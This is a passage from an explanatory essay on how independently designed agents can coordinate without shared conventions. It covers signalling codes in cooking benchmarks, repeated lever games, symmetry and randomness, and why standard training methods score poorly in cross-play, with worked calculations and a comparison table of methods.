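The impossibility proof depends on the premise that A is equally likely to use a code and its swapped counterpart. Suppose the onions are on the left of the kitchen and the broccoli on the right, and A stands on the left to ask for onion soup. Most people would probably understand this at once. If every partner uses that code, B can read it the same way each time and earn 20 points on every dish without needing memory.

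The worst-case result holds only for sets of partners that are closed under relabelling, meaning that for every partner in the set, another uses the same signals with the meanings swapped. The average is zero only if the two are also equally common. Unequal penalties for sending signals can also break this symmetry, since a code may then be better than its swapped counterpart.

If a share $p$ of partners use the natural code and the rest use the reverse, a cook who always assumes the natural code averages $20(2p-1)$ points per dish. With $p = 0.9$, that is 16 points per dish, or 128 over eight dishes. A cook who starts with the natural code and switches if the first result shows it was wrong averages $16 + 7 \times 20 = 156$ over the same eight dishes. Adapting adds 28 points in this case, 140 when the two codes are equally common, and none when all partners use the natural code.

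People often find the same code natural. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who shares no language with the shopkeeper and waves a red hat to ask for strawberries instead of blueberries. It also mentions a well-known finding from psychology that people from many cultures, when asked which of two shapes is "bouba" and which is "kiki", call the jagged one "kiki". In both cases, people match a feature of the signal with a feature of the thing it stands for.

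Ma and colleagues tested whether artificial agents would learn to do this through self-play. In their card game, each player has five cards, each with a number and a letter, and both players can see both hands. One player, the hinter, knows which of the other's cards is the target and shows one of its own cards as a hint. The other player, the guesser, then guesses the target. If the hinter holds a copy of the target, the obvious hint is to show it. Other hints take more thought. Suppose each player has only two cards: the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the hinter holds 1B and 3C. The hinter would show 1B if the target were 1B, so 3C must mean 2A, although the two cards have nothing in common.

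Most of the network designs tested scored near chance in cross-play. The one design that did better used attention, which lets a network compare its inputs with one another, and took the features of each possible action as input alongside the cards. Its agents fell into two groups, one giving hints that resembled the target and the other giving hints that differed from it as much as possible. Agents from separate runs coordinated almost perfectly within a group, but across groups they scored close to zero, which is worse than picking a card at random.

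So the features had narrowed the many possible codes to two, but the training method did not determine which one the agents learned. Two opposite codes are enough for the impossibility proof. A convention of matching like with like suits human partners, and Ma and colleagues report that agents of the successful design did as well with people as people do with each other. The same convention fails with an agent from the group that prefers contrast, so whether a code is natural depends on the population of partners.

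The Simple test-time kitchen also has a code that seems natural, in which a marker on the top counter asks for the ingredient at the top of B's room, but the rules don't favour it. Turning B's room upside down and swapping the two ingredients leaves the room unchanged, and no rule links the top of A's room to the top of B's. An agent that knew only the rules and numbered the squares in its own way could not tell this code from its reverse. To prefer it, both partners need to picture the kitchen as a whole and agree on which way is up.

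The agents in OvercookedV2 can do that because the benchmark doesn't scramble the labels during testing. Gessler and colleagues randomly swapped the ingredients while training some of their agents, using a method called other-play, but they gave all agents the ordinary view in cross-play. Partners therefore share the recipe numbering and map orientation, and a fixed convention based on either could work if enough designers chose it.

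In the Wide kitchen, both ingredients are available on both sides, so standing on the left doesn't indicate either one. The program by Claude Fable 5.1 that signals by position still uses left for recipe 0 and right for recipe 1. This puts the recipe numbers in order from left to right, as English is read.

Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that the models' shared training may help independently written programs coordinate. High cross-play scores in the test-time kitchens could therefore come partly from programs making the same first guess about the code. Testers could measure this by pairing each program with a partner that uses the reverse of the program's initial code. A program that relies on the shared guess would lose points on dish after dish, while one that adapts would recover after a mistake or two.

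### Average partners and worst-case partners

A natural code helps on average but doesn't protect against the worst case. If one partner in a thousand uses the reverse code, a cook with a fixed reading averages almost 20 points a dish but loses 20 on every dish with that partner. Cross-play scores are averages over the partners tested, so they describe performance with a typical partner and can hide complete failure with a rare one.

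For policies with memory, the worst case depends on how the partner may behave. B earns 20 points per dish after the first only if A keeps its code. If A swaps codes after every dish, a cook who relies on the last result gets every dish after the first wrong. If A picks a code at random for each dish, no policy can average more than zero in the simplified game.

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) studies this limit in games that repeat forever. In one example, Alice has two actions and Bob has three. Each round, the pair earns 2 points if both choose their first action or both choose their second, and nothing if they mismatch. Bob's third action always earns the pair 1 point. One possible Bob plays his first action until Alice uses her second, then switches to his third for good. The other plays his second action until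 Alice uses her first, then also switches to his third for good.

If Alice knew which Bob she had, she could earn 2 points in every round. But she doesn't know, and her first move can ruin the partnership before she has learned anything. Her best strategy against both is to toss a coin and stay with the result, which averages 1.5 points per round. People might well behave as Bob does, falling back on a safe routine after a partner does something unexpected.

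Loftin and Oliehoek also consider forgiving partners, with whom no mistake is permanent. If Alice settles on one action for good, she will eventually get that action's full average reward, whatever happened before. Even so, no algorithm lets Alice do as well with every such Bob as the best single action would, because Bob can keep increasing the time he needs to settle down, so that Alice never finds out what an action is worth in the long run.

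Their theorem covers the repeated lever game with at least three identical levers. With $N$ levers and 1 point for a match, some forgiving Bob can hold Alice to an average of almost

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$$

points per round below what the best single lever would earn. For ten levers, that is about 0.32 points.

This result does not apply to earlier guarantees, which require that Alice can judge each strategy within a limited number of rounds. Fictitious play, an ordinary learning rule, breaks that assumption. A player using it chooses the best response to the partner's past actions, counted over the whole game. If Bob plays this way and Alice changes levers after pulling the same one for 100 rounds, he will take more than 100 further rounds to follow her. The longer they have played, the longer Alice has to wait to see whether a change was worthwhile.

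Loftin and Oliehoek suggest limiting the guarantee to partners who adapt rationally to the shared goal. This would exclude a cook who swaps codes after every correct dish, because each swap discards a code that has just worked.

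## How a shared history breaks ties between equivalent choices

Haller and Crawford (1990) assumed that both partners in a repeated coordination game adapt rationally to a shared goal. The players see each other's choices after every round but have no common names for their options.

At the start of the lever game, a player can't tell the levers apart. Haller and Crawford therefore limit players in such games to strategies they call attainable. Goyal and Janssen (1996) explain in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* that a player must treat options alike until something distinguishes them, and that players in indistinguishable positions must use the same strategy. On the first pull, each player must therefore choose every lever with equal probability. Players with the same strategy can still pull different levers, because each makes its own random choice.

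The history of play can make the levers distinguishable. Once both players have pulled the same lever, both can identify it as the one they matched on, even without a shared name for it. "Pull that lever again" is then an attainable strategy, with the past success as a precedent. (Goyal and Janssen object that relying on a precedent is itself a convention.) Haller and Crawford look for the attainable strategies with the highest expected reward over the whole game. They show that these strategies can form an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by departing from them at any point.

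### Two levers and three levers

With two levers, the players match on the first pull half the time. Suppose they miss, because one pulled lever X and the other pulled lever Y. Each can now stay with its own lever or switch to its partner's. If both stay, they miss again, and if both switch, they also miss. They match only if exactly one of them switches. Their positions are still alike, so both must switch with the same probability $s$, and the chance of a match is

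$$2s(1-s) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The best they can do is to toss a coin ($s = \tfrac{1}{2}$), which gives the same odds as the first pull. The history of failures doesn't help them, and the first match takes an average of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2$$

rounds. People who meet head-on in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side are in this position.

With three levers, the players match on the first pull only one time in three. But if they miss, they have pulled two different levers, and the third is the only one that neither has touched. Both can identify it from the history, so both pull it and match in round two. The average is

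$$\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 2 = \tfrac{5}{3}$$

rounds. The larger game is easier because its mismatches are informative. After a miss with two levers, each lever is one player's last choice and the other player's alternative, so neither stands out. A miss with three levers leaves one that stands out for both.

The difference also affects the score. Suppose each match earns 1 point and the players keep pulling the same lever once they match. Over ten rounds they average 9 points with two levers and 9.3 with three. Players who ignored the history and pulled at random would average 5 points with two levers and 3.3 with three.

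### Larger numbers of levers

Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, worked out the best play for reaching a first match quickly with any number of levers. They minimized the average time to a match and, separately, the time within which a match is certain.

| Levers | Shortest average time (rounds) | Shortest guaranteed time (rounds) |
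|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No guarantee |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | No guarantee |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.67 | No guarantee |
| 7 | 2.71 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.8 | No guarantee |

Two simple rules produce these results. Under the wait-or-move rule, each player pulls a random lever and, after a miss, tosses a coin each round between its own first lever and its partner's. This turns a game with $m$ levers into the two-lever game, which takes two more rounds on average. The total is therefore

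$$\frac{1}{m} \cdot 1 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) \cdot 3 = 3 - \frac{2}{m}.$$

Even with a million levers, the average stays below three rounds.

Under the loop-avoidance rule, the players instead pull levers that nobody has touched, as in the three-lever game. Each miss uses up two levers. With five levers, a first miss leaves three untouched and a second leaves one, so the third round is certain to succeed. With an odd number $m$ of levers, the players need at most $(m+1)/2$ rounds.

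With seven levers, no single rule achieves both times in the table. Loop avoidance guarantees a match within four rounds but takes three on average. Wait-or-move averages 2.71 rounds, though an unlucky pair may need many more. Kuusisto and Rönnholm proved that for every number of levers except four, only one rule achieves the shortest average time. This helps strangers, because if several rules were equally good, they would also have to coordinate on which one to use.

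Players can sometimes do better by giving up a round in the hope of creating a useful precedent, as they do in some of Haller and Crawford's examples. Suppose players with ten levers may also sit out a round. Sitting out earns nothing, but if one player sits out while the other pulls, exactly one lever has been used, and both can pull it next. If each player sits out with probability one third until somebody pulls a lever, and they use wait-or-move after a miss, the average time to coordinate falls from 2.8 rounds to about 2.5.

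### Structural protocols and what symmetry rules out

The table gives no guaranteed time for even numbers of levers. Proving that none exists requires an exact account of what strangers without common labels can do. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2020), in *Gradual Guaranteed Coordination in Repeated Win-Lose Coordination Games*, give one using structural protocols. They define a protocol $\Sigma$ as a rule that, for every game $G$, history $H$ and player $i$, returns the set of choices that the player may make.

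A renaming relabels the players and their choices without changing the structure of the game. It must turn winning combinations into winning combinations and losing ones into losing ones. It must also turn the choices made in each past round of one history into the choices made in the same round of the other. If $\beta$ relabels the players and $\pi$ relabels the choices, a protocol is structural when every renaming from $(G, H)$ to $(G', H')$ satisfies

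$$c \in \Sigma(G, H, i) \iff \pi(c) \in \Sigma(G', H', \beta(i)).$$

A player's permitted choices depend on the structure of the game and its history, but never on names. This rule is close to Haller and Crawford's notion of an attainable strategy, but it specifies which choices are possible instead of how likely they are.

Suppose two players want to meet at one of two places, and after the first round Ann is at the left place and Ben is at the right one. If we swap the names of the players and also the names of the places, the history stays the same. So if a structural protocol lets Ann stay, it must also let Ben stay, and the same holds for moving. If both stay or both move, they miss each other again, and the longer history has the same symmetry. No structural protocol can therefore guarantee that they ever meet.

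The argument extends to any even number of levers. The levers can be divided into pairs, and a renaming can swap the two players and the levers in each pair. Whenever one player may pull a lever, the other may pull the other lever in its pair, so the two choices never match. With an odd number of levers, any such pairing leaves at least one lever over, and the renaming leaves that lever unchanged. Loop avoidance works by using up the other levers until only one is left.

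A third agent can remove the obstacle. Suppose three agents want to meet at one of two places, and each can see only who is at its own place. After the first round, at least two of them must be together. Each agent then stays if it has company and moves if it is alone, so all three are together by round two. If they choose their first places by coin toss, they need 1.75 rounds on average, which is faster than two agents can manage.

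The three agents follow the same rule and start in equivalent positions, as the pair did. But after the first round, one place has two agents and the other has one, so swapping the places' names would change the history. This depends on the number of agents as well as the number of places. Four agents can split two and two, which leaves the places equivalent. Each agent would then have company and stay where it was.

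### Priority orders and patience

Players can also coordinate if something other than the history already distinguishes them. Goranko and colleagues consider a priority order, which is a ranking that all the players know. With two players and two levers, the higher-ranked player repeats its first choice after a miss and the other switches to match, so the second round is certain to succeed. The renaming problem that Ann and Ben faced does not arise here, because swapping the players would change which one ranks higher.

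For larger groups, the time needed to coordinate depends on what the players can see. The most senior player keeps its choice and the others fit theirs to it, in order of rank. With three players and ten options each, Goranko and colleagues' bounds guarantee success within 3 rounds if everyone sees all the choices, 19 if each player sees only the players whose choices currently fit its own, and 100 if each sees only its own choices. In the last case, the players have to work through the possible combinations in a fixed order.

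Different levels of patience can break ties just as a ranking can. A player's patience threshold is the largest number of rounds for which it will repeat a choice while nothing else changes. Suppose Ann's threshold is two rounds and Ben's is five. If their choices differ in round one, both repeat them in round two, and Ann switches to Ben's choice in round three. Neither needs to know the other's threshold, whereas a priority order works only if both know it. In general, if every player can see all the choices, the group succeeds within one round more than the sum of all the thresholds except the highest.

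The thresholds must differ, since two equally patient players would give up at the same moment and swap places. Goranko and colleagues point out that a designer can give the members of a team different thresholds in advance, but designers who have never met can't ensure that theirs differ. If two of them each pick a threshold from one to ten at random, the thresholds will be equal one time in ten.

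### When coordination requires randomness

These cases show when two players who follow the same rule need to randomize. If their rule involves no chance and ignores names, they must mirror each other whenever some renaming swaps them and leaves the game and its history unchanged, like the identical cooks who both keep going for the only plate. If every mirrored combination fails, as with two levers after a miss, only independent random choices can separate them.

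The players don't need chance if they can both identify a mirrored combination that succeeds, such as the untouched third lever, or if no renaming can swap them because one is senior or less patient. The cooks in the test-time kitchens have different roles from the start, so they don't need chance if both follow the rule "the cook with the display keeps its code and the other cook adapts".

Random choices must also be independent. Kuusisto and Rönnholm give the example of two computers that run the same pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows from its starting value. If the generators are synchronised, the computers could switch in the same rounds and never match.

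Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, apply this reasoning to teams of artificial agents. Developers often give every member of a team a copy of the same neural network to make training more efficient, but copies that receive equivalent observations can't reliably take different roles. Their test case is the XOR game, in which two players each choose one of two actions and score only if their actions differ. It is the two-lever game with one player's labels swapped.

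The theoretical result concerns $n$ identical players who each generate $k$ random bits and announce them to the others. If all the strings differ, the players can use them to order themselves and take one role each. The highest achievable probability of success in an XOR game with $n$ players and $n$ actions is the probability that no two strings match. For two players it is $1 - 2^{-k}$, which is 50 percent for one bit and about 99.9 percent for ten.

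Patil and colleagues built this procedure into a network design called Diamond Attention. At each step, every agent draws a new random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it. Each agent still sees the whole task, but its network ignores information about teammates with lower numbers. The agent with the highest number therefore bases its action on the task alone, while the others also take account of the agents ranked above them.

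Diamond Attention succeeded every time in the XOR game, both with two players and with three players and three actions. Six standard methods never succeeded when each agent took its most probable action. When the agents instead sampled actions from their learned probabilities, those methods did no better than chance, succeeding half the time with two players and 22 percent of the time with three. The Multi-Agent Transformer also scored perfectly in both games. Its agents decide one after another in a fixed order, which acts as a priority order and breaks the tie without random numbers.

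The random ranking was unnecessary in another task, where agents had to collect food that reappeared at random locations. A version of the network without the ranking did about as well as the full one, because the agents' different positions relative to the food already gave them different things to do.

The researchers also trained agents in a small StarCraft battle and moved them to a larger one without further training. The agents won 49.7 percent of the larger battles with the ranking, but none without it or when it was replaced with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. In the battles they had trained on, agents with the ranking won only 83 percent, while both other versions won all of them. This experiment is weaker evidence that randomness is necessary, because the units in a battle are in different positions and face different enemies, so the symmetry that makes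 the XOR game impossible is absent. The ranking may have helped for another reason, such as preventing the agents from relying on habits that suited only the smaller battle.

The method also has limits in the XOR game. Agents trained as a pair with three available actions failed completely when a third player joined, although random choices would have succeeded 22 percent of the time. With five players and five actions, training didn't converge. The agents are also copies of one network with a broadcast channel, which strangers in the test-time kitchens lack. Strangers would have to randomise through their visible actions, as in the wait-or-move rule.

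### Learning from failure without seeing the partner

All these rules except the slowest version of the priority order let the players see at least some of their partners' choices. But in many organisations, members learn only that a joint effort has failed. Blume and Franco (2002), in *Learning from Failure*, model this as a repeated game in which some unknown combinations of actions succeed and the rest fail. The members cannot fully observe each other's actions and must use attainable strategies. They play until they succeed or run out of time.

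Blume and Franco prove that an optimal attainable strategy always exists, and that it is an equilibrium. They also find that members should respond more slowly to failure when the future matters more, when the organisation is larger and when success is less likely. A plausible reason is that when several members change at once, it is hard for any of them to know which combinations the group has already tried. A member that waits loses some time but can keep better track of those combinations.

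Blume, Duffy and Franco (2009) tested predictions of this kind in the laboratory in *Decentralized Organizational Learning*. The task was difficult for each participant because the others were also learning. The results supported the model's predictions about the direction in which behaviour changes with conditions such as group size and the weight of future rewards. People could show these effects without playing optimally.

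### Whether people find the optimal rule

Blume and Gneezy had already tested optimal learning in repeated coordination games in *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000). They found evidence of it when the task made few mental demands and the players had limited information. Irrelevant information and a more complex task both hindered optimal learning. Players did not always use the optimal strategy, even when only one strategy was optimal.

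In a later experiment, *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge* (Blume and Gneezy, 2010), two players saw a disc divided into five equal sectors, two black and three white. They won money if they both picked the same sector. Each saw the disc turned at random and possibly flipped over, so they could not use "top" or "left" as a label. In the main version, the black sectors were separated by one white sector on one side and two on the other. Both players could in principle identify the single white sector and match every time. If both picked a black sector at random, they would match only half the time.

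Only 11 of 30 participants picked the unique sector on their first attempt with a partner. Part of the reason is that some didn't notice it, since they couldn't coordinate even with themselves when they played both parts. But participants also chose differently when playing with themselves than with someone else, which suggests that some saw the unique sector and doubted that their partner would. Such doubts can be reasonable, because if everyone who misses the unique sector picks black, the unique sector is the better choice only when more than a third of partners choose it too.

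Blume and Gneezy then let people show that they had understood by offering 100 participants a choice between this game and one with two identical sectors, where players match half the time. Of the 34 who chose the five-sector disc, 27 picked the unique sector. This could simply mean that people who had noticed the sector were more likely to choose the disc, so the researchers ran two further sessions in which only one partner could choose between taking $6 and playing the five-sector game for $10. Of the other partners, 45 of the 77 who knew about this choice picked the unique sector, compared with 18 of the 80 who didn't know.

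The disc is unique from the start, whereas the third lever becomes unique only after a miss. In both cases, a player has to notice what is unique and expect the partner to notice it too. A program can easily apply the three-lever rule, but it gains nothing if the partner stays with the lever it chose first.

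## Whether forming a protocol needs an earlier agreement

Rules for turning a shared history into a convention work only if the partners' rules are compatible. Suppose the cooks' codes clash and the first dish is wrong. A rule that the cook with the display keeps its code and the other adapts would fix this at once. So would the opposite rule, in which the first cook swaps its signals and the second keeps its reading. But if the cooks follow different rules, either both adapt or neither does, and their codes still clash.

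To agree on a code during play, the cooks therefore need compatible rules for learning, and choosing those rules is another coordination problem. They could solve it with a rule for choosing rules, but they would have to agree on that one too. Goyal and Janssen conclude from this regress that individual rationality can't produce conventions from nothing, and that new ones emerge only where the players already share an older one.

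### Repeat or alternate

Goyal and Janssen consider the two-lever game repeated forever, where each player sees all the other's choices. Suppose Ann and Ben both pull the left lever in round one. If both keep pulling it, they will match in every later round. They will also match every time if both alternate between the levers, because there is only one other lever to switch to. Both rules fit the first round, and either earns the maximum if both players follow it. But if Ann repeats and Ben alternates, they fail to match in round two.

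Infinitely many rules fit any finite record, however long, but differ on what to do in the next round. After ten matches on the left lever, for example, Ben may be following "always left" or "left ten times, then right". Goyal and Janssen, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, call this the projection problem. It resembles the ordinary problem of induction but is harder because Ben is learning about Ann while she learns about him.

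Goyal and Janssen, drawing on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, argue that ten successes alone don't give Ann a reason to continue. She should follow the precedent only if Ben will, and Ben has no independent reason to follow it either. Failures can similarly persist. If Ann always pulls left and Ben always pulls right, each can keep expecting the other to give in next time.

Haller and Crawford avoid these difficulties by assuming that the players use an optimal pair of strategies. Goyal and Janssen object that this could mean either that each player works out a plan that would be best for the pair and does her own part of it, or that the two choose a plan together, which strangers can't do. The two readings are equivalent only when there is a single best plan, but Haller and Crawford mention two ways to stay coordinated, repeating and alternating.

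With three levers and no shared names for them, the players have a single best plan. After a match, the other two levers look alike, so the players can't agree on which to switch to and have to repeat. After a miss, they both choose the untouched lever and stay there. Goyal and Janssen accept that players who each look for the best joint plan will coordinate here, and also with five levers if they care little enough about the future. Kuusisto and Rönnholm's proof that the fastest rule is nearly always unique doesn't extend this result to other games, because it covers play only up to the first match. With six or more levers, the fastest rule narrows the game to two levers after a miss. Once the players match on one of them, they can again either repeat or alternate.

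Even "repeat" depends on a shared language. In an example adapted from Goodman, one player calls the two actions "top" and "bottom". The other uses "tottom" for the top action through a certain round and for the bottom action afterwards, and "bop" for the reverse. If they first match in that round and each then repeats the same action in their own terms, they choose different actions in the next round, and each can accuse the other of switching.

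### Beliefs that already fit together

Bayesian learning seems to avoid this problem, because a player's initial beliefs can favour one rule over others that fit the record equally well. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider players who begin an endlessly repeated game with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. If these beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use, the players eventually predict each other accurately and their play approaches an equilibrium. A simple way to meet this condition is for each player's initial beliefs to give the partner's true strategy positive probability, a "grain of truth".

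Goyal and Janssen show how much this matters with an example like the following. Ann pulls the left lever in every round. For each $k \ge 0$, Ben assigns probability $\tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^k$ to her pulling left for $k$ rounds and right in every round after that. However many times he has seen her pull left, he thinks the chance that she pulls right next is two thirds. He therefore pulls right in every round and never matches her, even though he applies Bayes' rule correctly.

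Now suppose that Ben had given "always left" a probability of 1 percent at the start and reduced the others in proportion. After $t$ rounds, its probability is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 3^{-t}}.$$

This reaches 45 percent after four rounds. Ben then thinks Ann is more likely to pull left than right, and he joins her in round five. A smaller grain of truth would also have worked, but more slowly.

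Ben can't protect himself by giving every possible strategy a positive probability, because he can do that only for strategies on a list, and even an infinite list can't hold them all. Ann's strategy has to be on his list, and his strategy has to be on hers. Goyal and Janssen argue that this amounts to a shared convention about which strategies are normal. They add that later work by Kalai, Lehrer and others allows the convention to be vaguer if players need to predict only the near future.

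The players may also reach a poor equilibrium. In the two-lever game, tossing a coin in every round is an equilibrium, since neither player can do better against a partner who does the same. Two Bayesian learners could each correctly predict that the other will toss a coin and still match only half the time.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, asks whether cautious players could instead consider a broad set of strategies, chosen without any particular equilibrium in mind. Such a set should include trivial variants of its rules, such as the rule that always does the opposite of another. Suppose Ann picks a rule from the set that involves no chance. The set then contains a rule for Ben that avoids her lever in every round. If Ann could learn to predict every Ben in the set, she would learn to predict this one, and keeping her rule would be a mistake.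 So in many games, players can't both learn to predict every strategy in the set and find their own best reply within it. Nachbar infers that players can be sure of both only if substantial adjustment takes place before play begins. He allows that cautious players may still learn without this adjustment, but their caution doesn't guarantee it.

### When a conflict of interest helps

In *Breaking the Symmetry*, Bhaskar (1997) calculates how many points players lose when their rules clash in a game equivalent to two rounds with two levers. Each player tosses a coin to choose a lever in round one, and does so again in round two if they failed to match. If both repeat their choice after a match, or both switch, they average 0.5 points in the first round and 0.75 in the second, or 1.25 in total. If one repeats and the other switches, they average 0.75 in total. (Bhaskar's payoff table gives 1.5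 instead of 1.25, which doesn't fit the probabilities in the text.) Players who choose between the two rules at random average 1 point, the same as if they ignored the history.

Bhaskar solves this by giving the players slightly different interests. Suppose two flatmates each choose between two chores, once a day for two days. The pleasant chore is worth 2 points to whoever does it and the unpleasant one 1 point, but both get nothing if they choose the same chore. If they choose different chores on the first day, they could keep them on the second day or swap.

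If the rule is to keep the same chores, the person who gets the pleasant one earns 4 points over the two days and the other earns 2. In equilibrium, each tries for the pleasant chore with probability 5/7, and they choose different chores on the first day only 41 percent of the time. If the rule is to swap, both earn 3 points once they have chosen differently, so neither has a reason to compete for the pleasant chore. Each then chooses by tossing a fair coin, and they choose different chores half the time. Their expected totals are about 1.62 points each with the keeping rule and 1.83 with the swapping rule, so both can see before they start that swapping is better.

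In theory, any difference between the chores is enough. But the advantage of swapping shrinks roughly with the square of the difference. If the pleasant chore is worth 1.1 points instead of 2, swapping is better by only 0.003 points, which a less exact player could easily miss. Bhaskar also finds that sufficiently patient players in an endless game have infinitely many optimal conventions, because they can even out their rewards in many ways. The cooks share every reward, so they have no conflict to help them choose a rule.

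### The same regress among designers of agents

Machine-learning researchers encountered this problem in other-play, a method that trains a pair to score well even when random symmetries of the task shuffle each partner's labels. Treutlein and colleagues examined whether other-play is the best method to recommend to designers who share no labels. They call this the label-free coordination problem, and they score an algorithm by its average result in cross-play between agents trained by different designers. Hu and colleagues had argued that other-play was optimal, but they assumed that only one policy could achieve other-play's highest score.

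A game with two rounds and two levers is enough for a counterexample. The players gain 1 point for a match and lose 1 for a miss, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. Repeating after a match and switching after a match both average 0.5 points when the partners share the rule, which is the best that other-play can achieve. Shuffling the labels gives no reason to prefer either rule, because the shuffle stays the same for the whole episode and "repeat" means the same thing whatever the levers are called. When a repeater meets a switcher, every match in the first round leads to a miss in the second, and the pair averages −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues found that other-play learned one rule in some training runs and the other rule in others.

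They then added a way to break ties. Each designer trains several policies and records how each one plays. The designer replaces the labels in the records with numbers based on order of appearance, so that "left, left" and "right, right" become identical. A neural network with random weights turns each record into a number, and the designer keeps the policy whose records have the highest average. All the designers use the same network, so it ranks the rules in the same order for each of them.

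The method needs enough candidates that at least one follows the preferred rule. If training produces each of two rules half the time, the chance that no candidate follows the preferred rule is one in four with two candidates and about one in four billion with 32. Treutlein and colleagues used up to 32, and their cross-play scores came close to the theoretical maximum. They also proved that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free problem.

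Even so, they rejected it as a solution to zero-shot coordination. Designers who all use the same random network have made an arbitrary agreement in advance, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without one. They concluded that the label-free problem was the wrong way to formalize the task.

Another of their games shows that tie-breaking can also fail to select the most sensible policy. Two players try to match in the first two rounds, and one of them has an unrelated task in the third. Because this task gives them different roles, other-play can learn a policy in which one particular player switches after a miss and the other stays. But the task gives no reason to choose one player over the other to switch. Treutlein and colleagues would rather have both players randomise after a miss, but that policy scores lower on the label-free problem, so no optimal algorithm for the problem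 would learn it. Similarly, having the display distinguishes one cook from the other but doesn't settle which of them should adapt.

### How much the partners have to share

One reply to the regress is that some rules are simpler than others. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a shared preference for simplicity could justify repeating after a match. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) develops this idea for games like the one with the chores and tests it in the laboratory. One efficient rule gives the better chore each time to whoever has earned less so far. For very patient players, this produces a pattern that begins ABBA BAAB and never settles into a cycle. This pattern comes closest to equal shares, but no machine with a fixed amount of memory can generate all of it. Taking turns is the simplest efficient rule, in the sense that it needs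 the least memory. Groups of two and three participants overwhelmingly took turns, although they had no chance to agree on it beforehand.

The experiments are good evidence that people can escape the regress in practice, but they don't show that simplicity is independent of what people share. A short computer program can produce the more complicated pattern, so the choice between the two rules depends partly on how one measures simplicity. The participants had also presumably taken turns many times before. These games also involved some conflict of interest, which gives players a reason to rotate that the cooks don't have.

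A learner could instead prepare for many possible partners. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that Nachbar's partner, who avoids Ann's lever forever, also hurts himself. No sensible player would act this way, so Ann doesn't need to predict such a partner. Norman proves that in coordination games, players can start with uniform beliefs over all strategies that look back a limited number of rounds and still approach an equilibrium. The limit must be large enough, and both players must know it. Otherwise a partner who has been predictable for a thousand rounds might still do something new. The proof also relies on a rule that suits both players, which is to randomise until they match and then follow a definite plan.

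*Fixed points in mortal population games*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes a looser kind of hedging. It discusses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent's model can cover some aspects of its environment and leave the rest open. Newton's laws are a partial model of this kind, since they predict how an object falls but not tomorrow's weather. A partial model of a partner might predict only that the partner keeps a code that has worked, and leave open what the partner does after a mistake.

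A cook could act on that assumption by tossing a coin after each wrong dish to decide whether to change its code. In the simplified game with two recipes, this gives the pair an even chance of getting the next dish right if the partner never changes its code, always changes it after a mistake, or tosses a coin too. Over eight dishes, the average score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{8} 20\left(1 - \frac{2}{2^k}\right) \approx 120.$$

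Cooks who agree on which of them adapts average 140 points, while cooks whose rules clash average zero. Tossing a coin averages 20 points less than a shared rule, but it works with partners who follow either rule. With coin tosses, the chance that all eight dishes are wrong is 1 in 256.

The regress therefore rules out guaranteed success but not a high probability of it. Goyal and Janssen's own definition of coordination allows for this, since it requires only that the players eventually settle on one solution with a probability arbitrarily close to 1. Random choices can get the players to a first success but don't determine what they do next. The cook who tosses a coin still needs a partner who sticks with a code that has worked.

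This is a small thing to share, and designers always share something. They read the same description of the task, and those who use language models to write their agents also draw on the models' shared training data. In the improved version of zero-shot coordination proposed by Treutlein and colleagues, designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not on random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes a separate implementation, which has to work across a range of tasks.

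This proposal would allow an idea such as "keep doing what worked" but not a particular random network. Treutlein and colleagues admit that the boundary is vague. The rule "the partner with the information keeps its code" is as short and general as "keep doing what worked". But the opposite rule would work just as well, so sharing either one comes close to agreeing on a convention in advance.

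## What standard training methods learn instead

Gessler and colleagues trained recurrent networks that had enough memory to adapt in the test-time kitchens. The networks could have represented a rule such as "interpret the markers differently after a wrong dish", but training did not produce one, or at least not one that worked with unfamiliar partners.

Gessler and colleagues tested four methods in these kitchens, with ten independent training runs each, and averaged the scores over 500 episodes. Chirra and colleagues later published scores for two more methods, MEP and GAMMA. The table shows average points per episode, first in self-play and then in cross-play.

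| Method | Simple: self-play | Simple: cross-play | Wide: self-play | Wide: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 | 194 | −30 |
| Self-play with augmented starting states | 161 | −55 | 137 | −12 |
| Other-play | 121 | −3 | 175 | −11 |
| Fictitious co-play | 35 | 6 | 95 | 23 |
| MEP | 7 | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| GAMMA | 4 | 7 | 24 | 10 |

Cook B could have beaten all of these cross-play scores by ignoring the markers and trying one soup, then the other. This would earn about 6.7 points per dish, or roughly 47 points over the seven dishes that a self-play pair delivers in the Simple kitchen and 65 over the ten or so in the Wide kitchen.

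### Self-play and wider starting states

Self-play rewards a pair only for its joint return, $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. In the simplified game with two recipes, a pair with a shared fixed code earns 160 points over eight dishes. The pair would still earn 160 if B also had a rule for switching codes after a wrong dish, because no dish would be wrong. Self-play therefore does not favor the policy that adapts.

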